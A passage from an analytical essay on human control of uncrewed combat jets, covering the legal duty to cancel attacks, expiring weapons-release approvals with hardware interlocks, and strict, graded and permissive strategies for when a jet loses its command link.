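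If an uncrewed jet withholds fire when attacked, the only loss may be the aircraft, because nobody is on board. The choice is harder if the attacker is approaching a crewed fighter beside the jet. The exemption for defending crewed platforms covers networked defence, so one aircraft may protect another, but it also requires operator supervision.

### The duty to cancel an attack

The directive is American policy, and the law of war applies separately. Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective or has special protection. They must also do so if the expected harm to civilians becomes excessive compared with the military advantage.

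The United States has signed but not ratified the protocol, although it accepts a general duty to take feasible precautions to protect civilians. Australia, where the MQ-28 was developed, is a party.

This part of the protocol mainly protects civilians on land. It covers an air-to-air attack if, for example, wreckage might fall on a town. For other combat in the air, Article 57(4) requires "all reasonable precautions" to avoid civilian losses. Many of these jets' first missions are likely to be air-to-air, but Rogoway (2026), in *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile*, mentions fit checks of the YFQ-44A with air-to-ground munitions. Attacks on ground targets would clearly fall under Article 57(2)(b).

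Critics of autonomous firing can argue that losing the link leaves no way to perform the duty to call off an attack once it is apparent that it is unlawful. Suppose an operator approves a target, loses the link and then learns from another radar that the target is an airliner. The operator can't stop the attack or pass the information to the jet, which could still stop it. The commander can't claim that the loss was a surprise, because jamming was foreseeable when the jet took off.

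The reply is that the law requires feasible precautions and does not require every weapon to be recallable. Nobody can recall an artillery shell, but firing one can still be lawful if the attacker checked the target and the shell lands soon afterwards. A commander can limit a jet similarly by approving only certain targets, in a certain area, for a short time. The directive's limits on time and area support this approach. Scharre reads them as barring the department from fielding autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography.

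The tighter those limits are, the more convincing the reply is. Suppose the jet may attack unidentified aircraft in a block of airspace 20 km square. If the approval lasted 30 seconds, an airliner flying at 250 metres a second could enter the block in that time only if it started within 7.5 km, and the operator could plausibly have checked for aircraft that close. If the approval lasted ten minutes, an airliner could enter from 150 km away. For periods that long, the jet would need closed airspace or a specific target that it could track without interruption.

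If the operator misidentified the target, even a short time limit can't correct the mistake. It only shortens the period in which someone might discover the mistake and be unable to act. Human Rights Watch wants a ban on weapons that by their nature select and engage targets without meaningful human control. It also criticises the directive for requiring "appropriate levels" of human judgment without defining them. That criticism is fair when the link is lost, because the directive doesn't specify whether judgment exercised ten minutes earlier is still appropriate.

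### The YFQ-42A's missile launch

Late in 2026, a YFQ-42A fired an AIM-120 at a digital target over the Mojave Desert. Stassis (2026), in *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*, reported on 1 December that it was the first CCA to fire such a missile from an internal bay. Earlier flights with inert weapons checked the aircraft's handling, its link to the weapon, and whether it carried out operators' commands precisely, according to an Air Force release quoted by Rogoway.

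The public accounts don't appear to identify who authorised the shot or whether that person was in a fighter or at a ground station. They also don't explain what the jet would have done if its command link had failed before or after the launch. Testers on a range normally plan for both cases, which suggests that these testers did too.

The clearest public statement of the rule came in July, when the U.S. Air Force announced the YFQ-44A's missile launch and said that "CCA will not autonomously employ weapons." It added that only a human operator decides to release a weapon and that the operator keeps command of the aircraft at all times. In the same announcement, General Dale White said the tests showed that CCA can carry out the weapon employment sequence autonomously "within pilot-defined parameters".

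These statements are compatible if a person decides to fire and the software then carries out the launch. They leave the first case above open, because the "parameters" could include permission to shoot a minute later. The promise of command at all times can't be kept while the link is lost. Taken literally, it means that a CCA may not fire without a link, which is stricter than the directive. But the Air Force could change this policy without changing the aircraft, so an assessor would need to see the rule in the design.

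It is also unclear whether either CCA has gone through senior review. According to Human Rights Watch, a Pentagon spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to undergo it, and an official declined to discuss individual systems in 2023. A jet that fires only at targets an operator has selected wouldn't need the review.

### An authority that expires

Engineers can build the rule into the jet as a weapons authority, a stored permission with a time limit. The operator's approval would list the permitted targets, the area, the number of missiles and the expiry time. The jet would authenticate the approval like any other order. Let A mean that a genuine approval is stored, M that the target is on its list and the jet has tracked it without a break, and P that both aircraft are inside the area, allowing for position error. With *t* for the present time and *t*ₑ for the expiry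 time, the rule is:

**Allow release only if A ∧ M ∧ P ∧ (*t* < *t*ₑ).**

Missing or contradictory information counts as false, and the permission runs out if nobody renews it. The jet therefore doesn't need to detect a lost link to become safe.

| Weapons state | What the jet may do | What ends the state |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Carry the missile | A new, genuine approval → authorised |
| Authorised | Fire at a listed target inside the area | Expiry, withdrawal or a broken track → safe; all launch conditions met → launching |
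| Launching | Open the bay and release one missile | Missile leaves → guiding; launch fails → safe |
| Guiding | Send updates towards the original target | The missile's own radar takes over, or the track is lost → safe |

The system cannot move from a lost link to the authorised state. A software update that allowed this would be a major change. Under the directive, changes to how a system moves between states may require new operational testing of the whole system.

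Suppose the jet needs 60 seconds to get within range and the link fails just after the operator approves the attack. If the approval expires after 40 seconds, the jet can't shoot in time, so a jammer can disarm it. If the approval lasts 90 seconds, the jet can still attack, but on a decision at least a minute old. If the Air Force wants no firing after a lost link, the approval should expire no later than the lost-link limit, which was ten seconds in the earlier example. Commanders and lawyers should choose the expiry time, since it determines how long the jet may act on an old decision.

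The timer also needs protection from spoofing. If the jet took the time from satellite navigation, a spoofer could set its clock back and make an approval last past its expiry. A simple onboard timer avoids this. Even with an error of one part in a million, it would drift by only 0.06 milliseconds in a minute.

Expiry also helps an operator who can no longer see the jet's status. If the last approval was for 40 seconds, the operator knows that the jet should be safe once that time has passed, and can warn or reassure nearby aircrews without a signal from the jet.

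Software alone shouldn't control the launch. A hardware interlock can keep the firing circuit open unless it receives a continuous signal from a small, separate computer that checks whether the launch is authorized. If that computer fails or loses power, the signal stops and the missile can't fire. Suppose a wrong release requires two interlocks to fail, and each fails once in 10,000 demands. If the failures are independent, both fail once in 100 million demands. But if both interlocks rely on the same faulty clock, the second adds almost no protection against that fault.

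Like the monitors described earlier, these interlocks can check a list, a boundary and a clock, but they cannot check whether the operator identified the target correctly. They also have no effect on a missile already launched.

When the link returns, an expired approval should stay expired, and the jet should need a new one before it can fire.

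## Does certified contingency logic limit autonomy in contested airspace?

A weapons approval can simply expire, but a jet that has lost its link keeps flying, and its commanders may want it to keep working. One argument holds that in war this pressure will make certified contingency behaviour irrelevant:

1. Opponents will break command links often.
2. Certified fallbacks are fixed and cautious.
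3. If a jet goes home when jammed, an opponent can defeat it by jamming alone.
4. Forces will therefore let the mission autonomy continue without a link.
5. Certification then constrains little that matters.

Different writers defend different parts of this argument. CSIS says the one critical weakness that today's uncrewed systems share is their continuous link to an operator. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2024) argued that better electronic warfare gives American leaders a reason to rethink their reluctance about weapons that make lethal decisions without a person. If the whole argument is right, the holding patterns and fuel rules described so far would protect people mainly in peacetime.

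### How often links fail

In 2023, Andrew Metrick of the Center for a New American Security said the US military should assume that its communications would "break and fail" in places (Losey, 2023, *Military must train to fight when communications break down*). The war in Ukraine supports this assumption. *The Autonomous Battlefield* (QOSHE, 2026) describes electronic warfare there as severing the links between operators and their machines.

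However, CSIS also reports that drones carry out roughly 80% of strike missions on both sides. If nearly all of them need a link, operators must be keeping enough links working to sustain that many strikes. One way is to use different links at different ranges. *We've Seen Autonomous Warfare and We're in Trouble* (Xen and Creedican) describes short-range quadcopters controlled by direct radio or by fibre-optic cable, which a jammer cannot affect. Longer-range drones combine direct radio, relays, satellites and mobile-phone networks with some autonomy.

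A satellite provider's speed limit, rather than a jammer, caused one of the most serious link failures of 2026. Ukrainian drones were using Starshield, the government version of SpaceX's Starlink satellite service. On 14 October, a Ukrainian electronic warfare specialist reported that the terminals now worked only at speeds up to about 160 km/h, according to The Insider's *SpaceX limits StarShield speeds on Starlink terminals used by Ukrainian drones* (2026). He said that Ukrainian forces had no warning and that the limit disrupted several missions. ChinaTalk's *WarTalk*, an interview with the military analyst Michael Kofman, describes how the limit grounded jet-powered interceptors and the strike drones that work 50 to 300 km behind the front.

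The 161 km/h limit on Ukraine's Starshield links was lifted after ten days but was back by 12 November, Zoria (2026) reports in *The 161 km/h cap is back on Ukraine's Starshield links*. President Zelenskyy said interceptors could no longer catch Russia's jet-powered drones in time, according to UNN's *Starshield restrictions hinder the interception of Russian drones*. It is disputed who ordered the limit, and Boserup concludes in *Who Decides Whether Ukraine's Drones Can Fly?* that public evidence does not settle the question or show how much harm the limit did.

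A combat jet cannot slow to 160 km/h to keep its link. A supplier's restriction could also cut off every jet using its satellite service at once, whereas a jammer affects only those within range. If ten jets then reached the same base together, each with ten minutes of fuel left, and landed two minutes apart, the last four would run out before landing. An assessor who checked the link-loss strategy one jet at a time would miss this. It is not publicly known whether either CCA depends on a satellite service.

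Small drones are an imperfect guide to jets, partly because they fly low. The curve of the earth blocks a ground transmitter's signal beyond about 40 km for a drone at 100 m altitude, but a jet at 10 km can receive the signal from about 410 km away. The jet is also within line of sight of many more jammers.

The link is also harder to jam when the controller is closer to the jet. Radio signals weaken with the square of distance, so a jammer 100 km from the jet needs 25 times the power of a fighter 20 km away to match the fighter's signal at the jet. To match the signal from a base 300 km away, it needs only a ninth of the base's power. These figures assume identical antennas. A jet can carry directional antennas and better radios than a cheap drone can, but an opponent will also spend more on jamming a jet.

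It is therefore reasonable to plan for frequent link loss, but there is no public evidence that combat jets would lose their links most of the time. The S-70 that came down in Ukraine may have lost its link, but the cause is disputed.

### Continuing as a certified fallback

Traditional aircraft do follow a fixed set of pre-approved actions when they lose contact with their pilots, as Search states, but the approved action does not have to be flying home. A jet that flies a stored oval over its patrol area for 20 minutes with its sensors on is as predictable as one that flies a stored route home, so it could equally satisfy DASA's reading of NATO's code.

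Certified fallbacks are therefore fixed, but they need not be cautious, and they can leave the aircraft some freedom. An authority could approve an area, a height band and a time limit instead of a path, if a verified monitor enforces those limits. The manufacturer would have to propose extra requirements for that kind of flight.

Software that can continue a patrol already exists. NAVAIR's *Navy demonstrates AI-enabled autonomy for future collaborative combat aircraft* describes a December test in which a simulated F/A-18 sent two real jet-powered target drones orders to defend patrol locations off California. When simulated enemy aircraft approached, the drones responded as tasked. Veronica Wesson, who leads a special projects team in one of the Navy offices responsible, said it was the first time they had flown a fully autonomous aircraft on a mission beyond the remote operator's sight.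 The test shows that the software can patrol, but not that it is safe to leave unsupervised, because the Navy does not mention cutting the link and a sea range has few bystanders.

Fighter pilots also need to know what the uncrewed jet will do when it loses contact. In *Five Imperatives for Developing Collaborative Combat Aircraft for Teaming Operations*, Penney (2022) calls for the Air Force to develop "Comm-Out" contingency plans and for CCA to behave in ways that the people flying with them expect. A pilot who knows that the jet will stay in its oval holding pattern for 20 minutes can plan around it.

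### The cost of going home

The case against an automatic return is strongest when the jet cannot reverse it. In the earlier examples, a jet 300 km from base declared its link lost after ten seconds. Suppose it must then land before anyone can give it another task. The flights home and back take 22.5 minutes each, and servicing takes perhaps an hour. Just over ten seconds of jamming would therefore remove the jet for about 105 minutes, and one jammer could do this to several jets.

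Letting the operator take control as soon as the link returns removes most of the advantage an opponent gains from brief jamming. A ten-second burst then does little to disrupt the mission, and the opponent must keep transmitting to keep the jet away, which makes the jammer easier to find and attack. Having the jet hold before returning also helps, because it forces the opponent to jam for longer.

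Predictable routes are a separate problem, because an opponent who learns the route home can wait beside it. Planners could approve four routes, choose one at random before take-off and tell air traffic controllers which it is. An opponent who could cover only one route would then have a 25% chance of choosing correctly. The certifier would have to check four routes instead of one, which is manageable. The routes would still meet near the runway, but that is usually where a jet's own side can best protect it.

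If the opponent only wants the jet to leave, jamming alone can defeat a jet that always goes home, even if it varies its route. To counter this, the jet needs permission to continue or a graded response that gives up the task in stages. But jamming still helps the opponent if the jet continues, because without its supervisor the jet is easier to deceive with decoys. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report critical of autonomous weapons, warns that opponents will use electronic warfare and manipulated behaviour to exploit reliance on autonomy.

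### Wartime settings and waivers

No public policy provides for a CCA to continue its task after losing its link, and no wartime setting for either aircraft has been published. The claim that forces will allow this is a forecast based on their incentives, existing exceptions and precedents from other weapons.

The Air Force's exception for missions that cannot wait for an airworthiness assessment could presumably cover a jet whose behaviour in a new mode nobody has assessed. Search writes that manuals for a type of mission, such as flight testing, "authorize risk that aircraft manuals do not", and he wants one for commanding autonomous software. A commander could also use such a manual to relax a link-loss strategy, though Search does not propose this.

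The Navy's Aegis system, which finds and attacks threats to ships, is a precedent for adjustable autonomy. According to an article in War on the Rocks, it lets a commander choose among four levels of autonomy based on the threat and factors such as the ship's location. The American Mind's *Machines Under Command* recommends a similar approach for other autonomous systems. It argues that the United States already trusts commanders to decide how freely people may fire, and that a commander who gives software the same freedom is responsible for the consequences.

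The comparison is incomplete because commanders have long experience of how trained people behave under a given order, but much less of how new software behaves, especially in conditions unlike its training. The article argues more convincingly that public institutions should set such a policy explicitly instead of letting it emerge from individual purchases.

Supporters of more autonomy do not usually propose removing all limits. Hvylya's *Petraeus Reveals the Real Autonomous Warfare Problem Hiding Behind the Drone Hype* summarises an article co-written by David Petraeus, a retired American general. According to the summary, commanders must set geographic boundaries, time limits, target criteria and abort conditions in advance, and plan for a loss of communications. An airworthiness authority could certify much the same boundaries and time limits.

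Evidence from Ukraine is mixed on what forces do under pressure. The Cipher Brief's *Autonomy on the Battlefield* argues that forces will need autonomous systems to survive and win. But RUSI's *Views from Ukraine on Digitalised Warfare*, published in November 2026, finds that AI and automation have mattered less to Ukraine's success than combining its systems and data. An air force that kept losing links might therefore spend on better links first, or on links and autonomy together.

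Some forces will probably let jets continue their missions after losing the command link in a major war. They would do better to prepare that mode in advance than to rely on waivers, because a waiver changes who accepts the risk without producing evidence about it. If testers examine only the automatic return and commanders select continuation on the first day of a war, the jets will fight in their least tested mode. The certifying authority could certify both modes and require ground crews to choose one before take-off. That choice should also limit what the jet may do on its own, so that jamming cannot switch it to a more permissive mode.

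### Limits on flying and limits on tactics

If a jet may continue after losing its link, certification can still limit where and how it flies. This matters to people on the ground because an unrestricted jet flying at 250 metres a second could be anywhere within 150 km after ten minutes, an area of about 70,000 square kilometres. A verified boundary around a block measuring 20 km by 20 km reduces that area to 400 square kilometres, less than 1% of the original.

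Certification has much less effect on tactics. Without breaking any flight limit, the mission autonomy could follow a decoy into a corner of the same block of airspace, leave a gap for a real attacker, or switch on its radar and reveal that a stealth fighter is nearby. Those choices may determine whether the patrol is of any use to the fighter's pilot.

Engineers can turn some tactical rules into limits. For example, the jet could keep its radar off unless an operator has approved its use, or follow a contact for no more than three minutes. Oktenli, writing for the Modern War Institute, proposes a layer of software that enforces limits on what autonomous systems may do. Programme offices could require this software, testers could test it and investigators could read its records after a mission. This would apply certification methods to tactics, though perhaps under a different authority.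 The software would help enforce rules about radar or time, but it would not help the jet judge whether a contact is a decoy.

Certification therefore constrains behavior that matters for bystanders' safety, but it mostly leaves important tactical choices open. It gives friendly aircraft partial protection, because their pilots can see from a boundary which airspace to avoid, but the boundary does not protect a pilot who has to enter that airspace.

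### Whether a person should stay connected

Search wants operators to judge surprising behaviour on its merits instead of assuming a malfunction. He has reviewed three volumes of CCA operating manuals drafted by Air Combat Command, but he says no guidance yet helps an operator decide whether a surprising agent is "smart or broken". He proposes rating tasks by how hard they are for the software, using probabilities drawn partly from simulators. The rating should rise when the operator is too busy to give orders often enough. He argues that if the Air Force will not allow software this latitude, it should buy remotely controlled drones or missiles instead.

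Search's approach works less well after the link is lost. Nobody can judge a surprise they cannot see, so they have to judge it beforehand, in simulators and tests. By his own reasoning, a task that continues without a link should also be rated as harder, because the operator cannot give any orders. Search gives a good argument for tolerating surprises under supervision, but he does not show that they are acceptable without it. Even in the future he describes, software would not select targets or employ weapons.

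Schwencke (2026), in *For the U.S., the autonomous battlefield must have a tether*, argues for keeping a human "on the loop", able to watch the system and step in. The article, which WorldNetDaily reprinted from Real Clear Wire, describes this preference as "more than a normative one". It does have practical benefits, since a connected operator can cancel an outdated order, warn the jet about friendly aircraft or notice that it is chasing a decoy. But if someone must always be connected, an opponent can stop the jet's mission and send it home by jamming the link. The position is most persuasive as a reason to invest in links that are hard to break.

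ARI doubts that supervision works well even with a command link. It argues that automation bias (people's tendency to trust a machine's answer) and short decision times turn supervision into rubber-stamping. Performance also degrades without warning in unfamiliar conditions. ARI accepts that autonomy is useful when communications fail, but wants a legal minimum of human involvement in lethal decisions. Project Ploughshares, a Canadian peace group, asks in *Agentic warfare and the role of the human* who is accountable when such a system acts unpredictably or an opponent interferes with it. Certifying the flight path addresses neither concern. An expiring weapons approval partly addresses ARI's concern because a person must have approved the target, but that person may have rubber-stamped it.

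### One patrol under three strategies

Suppose an opponent jams the patrol jet's link halfway through a one-hour patrol of a block 20 km square, 300 km from base. The jet has 62.5 minutes of fuel: 30 for the rest of the patrol, 22.5 for the flight home and 10 in reserve. Its navigation still works, and the operator can take control as soon as the link returns. The calculation ignores the ten seconds before the jet declares the link lost.

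A strict strategy sends the jet straight home. A graded one has it patrol on a stored path for five minutes, then move to a reserved holding area 40 km closer to base. A permissive one lets the mission autonomy keep choosing its own path inside the block until the patrol ends.

| | Strict | Graded | Permissive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol lost to 5 minutes of jamming | 10 min | None | None |
| Patrol lost to 15 minutes of jamming | 30 min | 13 min | None |
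| Patrol lost to 30 minutes of jamming | 30 min | 25 min | None |
| Ground under unsupervised flight (15-minute case) | 200 km of the route home | Patrol block, holding area and the 40 km between them | Patrol block |
| What friendly aircraft must avoid | The stored route home | The stored path, then the holding area | The whole block |

Under the strict strategy, the jet loses two minutes of patrol for each minute of jamming, because it has to fly back. After 15 minutes it is 200 km away, with just enough fuel to reach its block, turn round at once and land with its reserve intact. The permissive jet loses no patrol time, but the table measures only minutes in the block. If the jet spends 20 of those minutes on a decoy, its patrol may achieve less than one under the graded strategy.

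The strict strategy can put bystanders at more risk than the permissive one. If the block is over the sea and the route home crosses towns, the strict jet spends its 15 unsupervised minutes on the more dangerous part of the flight, while the permissive jet spends them over water and regains its link before it turns for home. If the jamming lasts longer than the patrol, all three jets fly at least part of the way home unsupervised.

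If a commander sends a friendly transport aircraft through the block ten minutes after the jamming starts, the strict jet will be 133 km along a known route and the graded jet will be in its holding area. The permissive jet could be anywhere in the block, so the transport has to fly around the block or rely on the jet's sensors to detect it.

The graded strategy looks best for most patrols, since it loses nothing to a short interruption and other pilots always know roughly where the jet is. The permissive strategy makes sense in closed, empty airspace when a gap of even a few minutes would let an attacker through. The strict strategy suits a training flight with a clear route home, where losing half a patrol matters little.
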